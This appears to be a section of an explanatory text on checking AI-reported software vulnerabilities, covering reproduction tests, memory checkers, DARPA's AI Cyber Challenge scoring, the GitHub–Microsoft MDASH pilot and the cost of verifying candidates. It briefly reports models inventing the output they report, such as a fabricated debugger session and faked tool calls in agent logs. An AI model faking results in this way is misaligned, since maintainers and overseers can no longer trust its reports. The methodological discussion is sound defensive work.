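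In the earlier example, a change makes a function return an empty result when it cannot find a user. If a reviewer comments that this will crash the profile page, a programmer could test the comment as follows.

1. Turn it into a prediction. "Opening the profile page of an unknown user will crash the server" names a starting point, an input and a result. "Error handling here is fragile" predicts nothing, so no test can confirm or refute it.
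2. Build the exact version of the program that the comment is about, in a sealed container.
3. Open the page of a user who exists. If that fails too, the setup is broken and a later crash would prove nothing.
4. Open the page of an unknown user, and have ordinary software save the output.
5. Repeat the test in a fresh copy, using only the written instructions.
6. Repair the suspected fault and run both requests again.

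If the reviewer is right, the results should look like this:

| Request | Version with the claimed bug | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Existing user | Shows the profile | Shows the profile |
| Unknown user | Crashes | Shows "not found" |

If the second request crashes both versions, either the repair is incomplete or the crash has another cause.

Many memory errors don't cause a visible crash. A C program that writes just past the end of an array may keep running normally and fail much later, or never. To catch these errors, programmers build the program with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which surrounds each array with forbidden zones and adds a check before each memory access. The program stops the first time it accesses a forbidden zone and prints the location of the fault. Berger used a tool of this kind on the SQLite advisories.

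Other flaws need a different signal. A tester can check whether a web application lets visitors read files outside the permitted folder by putting a marker file outside that folder and seeing whether any request returns it. Checking whether users can open each other's records requires two accounts and a record that only one of them should be able to open.

### What a successful test leaves open

A crash shows that a fault exists under the conditions of the test, but an attacker may be unable to create those conditions. For example, a test could crash the Linux kernel by calling `__set_memory()` with an unused address, which no real caller does. A more convincing test starts where an attacker would, such as with a network message or a file the program opens.

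The test may also detect something it created itself, as the wolfSSL proof did. The small program in Snyk's test set, whose `dbQuery` function only prints its text, could easily cause the same mistake. A tester might submit a fragment of a database command, find it in the output, and wrongly take that as confirmation of SQL injection. Running the test on a version known to be safe would expose the error, because the result would still be positive.

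A model can invent the output it reports, so that output doesn't count as a test result. The HTTP/3 report to curl included an invented debugger session, and METR found faked tool calls in the logs of real agents. The safe procedure is to accept only the test input from the model and have separate software run it.

Some findings concern what the program ought to do. For example, a shop might promise free delivery on "orders over £100", and a reviewer might report that an order of exactly £100 incurs a charge. A test can confirm the charge, but only the shop can decide whether it is a bug. Nor can a test settle whether it is a bug for a login to last a year, or for a program to offer a dangerous option that the manual clearly describes.

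Replaying an attack on a repaired version also has a limit, because a patch can block one input while others still trigger the fault. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* cites a review in which 2,634 of 3,067 AI-written patches (86%) blocked the attack supplied with the task. The reviewers said that figure greatly overstated the rate of successful repairs. A separate test, PatchBench, also checked whether patches fixed the underlying fault and left the program working. AI systems succeeded about half the time, and the best agent solved 59% of the tasks.

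### When the test finds nothing

A failed attempt to reproduce a bug sometimes disproves the finding. One example is the warning about division by zero in the Rust function `average`, because no test could make the divisor zero.

Usually the result is less clear. The logoff flaw that o3 found in Linux's file-sharing code is triggered only when a second connection uses the user's record just as the first one frees it. If the timing is right in one attempt in 10,000, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one failure. A bug may also need unusual hardware, a rare setting or an input that nobody has thought of, as with the small lcms2 file.

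A team that reports only reproduced findings will miss some bugs of this kind. It can miss fewer by recording "not reproduced" separately from "false" and having a person examine the more serious unreproduced findings.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a two-year competition around this kind of evidence. In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The 48 scored challenges were based on 24 open-source projects, including curl, and contained 63 vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of these themselves, basing them on past flaws, so that models could not recall them from training data.

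In AIxCC (2025), a system proved a vulnerability by submitting an input, which the organisers ran. Under the published rules, the maximum scores for proofs, patches and verdicts fell to half by the deadline, and the maximum for a complete bundle fell from 7 to 5.

| Submission | Maximum points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | A reproducible crash |
| Patch | 6 | Stopping every known proof for at least one vulnerability and passing the program's functionality tests |
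| Verdict on a static analyser's warning | 1 | Correctly judging the warning true or false |
| Bundle | 7 | Correctly linking a proof, a patch and a warning about the same flaw |

A bundle with a wrong link lost points. Each patch was tested against proofs of the vulnerability from rival teams and the organisers as well as its own team's, which is considerably stricter than replaying a single attack. A patch that blocked only its own team's input could therefore fail, and Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that teams could use their proofs to defeat other teams' patches.

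Teams could also submit a patch without a proof. The semifinal had required a proof with each patch, which disadvantaged systems that wrote good patches but struggled to find vulnerabilities.

To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each challenge score by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of a system's submissions to that challenge that were accurate. A proof that did not produce a reproducible crash counted as inaccurate, as did a patch that stopped no vulnerability. For a system with ten accurate submissions, the penalty works out as follows.

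| Inaccurate submissions | Accurate share *r* | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 50% | 94% |
| 15 | 40% | 87% |
| 40 | 20% | 59% |
| 90 | 10% | 34% |

This scoring is lenient, since a system could be wrong half the time and lose only 6% of its score. Coverity's developers considered even 30% false positives definitely bad. The organisers wanted to encourage experiments, and their software could reject a bad proof without taking up anyone's time, whereas a maintainer who receives a bad report has to read it.

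The penalty also had no effect on a system that scored zero in a challenge, because it multiplied the score. Eight of the 48 challenges contained no planted vulnerability. In those, a system that found no real bug could submit any number of false proofs without lowering its score, so the scores are weak evidence of how often systems raise false alarms on clean code.

Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the software under test. The harness gave the systems a starting point and largely determined in advance what counted as reachable. Five other challenges had no harness, and the organisers did not score them. An auditor of ordinary software often has to write the harness, and a badly written one can produce crashes that no real user could cause.

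Team Atlanta, a group from three universities and Samsung Research, won the $4 million first prize, according to Trail of Bits (2025). Trail of Bits itself came second, winning $3 million, and Theori came third, winning $1.5 million. All three systems combined language models with fuzzers. Typically a model picked out a suspicious piece of code and wrote a short script to generate an input that might trigger the fault. Even if the input failed, the fuzzer could use it as a starting point for other inputs.

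Two of the seven teams relied on fuzzing for their proofs and used models only in supporting roles. Neither reached the top three, but the teams differed in too many other ways to attribute that to the fuzzing. In The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, DARPA programme manager Carney sees evidence that finding a vulnerability may help a system write the patch.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

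Real projects don't have planted bugs and an automatic checker, so people still do much of the checking. In November 2026, GitHub and its owner Microsoft published the results of a pilot called Codename MDASH. According to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, the AI produced thousands of findings, and after checking and sorting them the pilot's staff sent 99 reports privately to the maintainers of six open-source projects. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, describes the steps.

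| Step | Who did it | Result by 15 November |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the code | Microsoft's MAI Cyber model | Thousands of findings |
| Remove duplicates | GitHub Security Lab | Not given |
| Confirm each problem and work out a fix | Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab | 99 private reports |
| Repair the code | The projects' maintainers | 55 fixed, with 14 of the fixes in a release |

The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. 商傳媒 reports that the researchers confirmed findings through repeated manual checking, and it mentions no separate stage in which software ran a proof for every finding. The researchers may well have run code during these checks.

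If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the raw findings became reports. An unknown number of the rest were duplicates, so this percentage doesn't measure the model's precision. If every fix addressed a real problem, at least 56% of the reports were correct. The true figure could be much higher, since the other 44 may have been waiting for a maintainer.

The manual checks took about two days per project. If this means two days of one person's time, the six projects took about 96 working hours, or roughly an hour per report. That would be less than three minutes for each of 2,000 raw findings, so people could not have examined most of them closely. If all seven researchers worked for two days on each project, the total was about 670 hours, or nearly seven hours per report.

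The maintainers' comments were favourable. An ImageMagick maintainer said that understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could begin, and that reports with checked suggestions made the work much faster. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on maintainers' available time. The comments came from participants in a pilot that GitHub and Microsoft publicised themselves, and all six projects had received money from a GitHub fund. Still, the 55 fixes are evidence that the maintainers took the reports seriously.

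Microsoft's researchers also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) lists 59 reports to the kernel's developers, 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes. The researchers demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Such an exploit is much stronger evidence than a crash because it shows what an attacker would gain. The lack of an exploit is weak evidence that a bug is harmless, since building one takes far more work than triggering the bug, and maintainers can fix the bug without one.

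### What it costs to check one candidate

Agents that search for vulnerabilities can suspect far more bugs than they can test. This includes systems such as Google's Big Sleep, which has found several vulnerabilities in real software. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the time spent forming suspicions with the time spent checking them in 300 runs of Qwen3.8-Flash on open-source projects. A second model read the logs and assigned the time for each step to one of the two activities.

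Checking took 73.8% of the time, and checking one suspicion cost 11.1 times as much as forming it. An average run produced 32 suspicions. The agent began to check 24 of them and abandoned 63% of those checks, which leaves about nine that it completed. (If the checking time is divided among all 24, each check costs only about four times as much as a suspicion. Divided among the nine, it costs about ten times as much, so the 11.1 probably describes a check that the agent finished.)

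When an agent abandons a check, the finding is neither confirmed nor refuted. A real bug can therefore go unreported because the agent spent its time on something else, even if it had suspected the bug from the start.

When an agent doesn't have time to check every candidate, a quick filter can help even if it wrongly drops some real bugs. Suppose an agent has 40 candidates, eight of them real, and has time for ten full checks. If it picks at random, it will confirm two real bugs on average, assuming that every check of a real bug succeeds. Now suppose a filter first removes half of the false candidates and wrongly drops 10% of the real ones. About 31% of the remaining candidates are real, so ten checks will confirm about three on average. The filter's mistakes would matter more if the agent had time to check all 40.

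The order of the checks matters for the same reason, and a defender can exploit this by adding harmless code that looks vulnerable. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added such decoys, five models found 38.7–60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities.

Someone also has to do the checking. In the MDASH pilot, Microsoft and GitHub did most of it before the maintainers saw anything. VulnCheck objects that Anthropic's OSS Scanner leaves that work to the maintainers. ImageMagick's maintainer estimated 30 to 60 minutes just to read and understand a report, so 2,000 unchecked reports would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.
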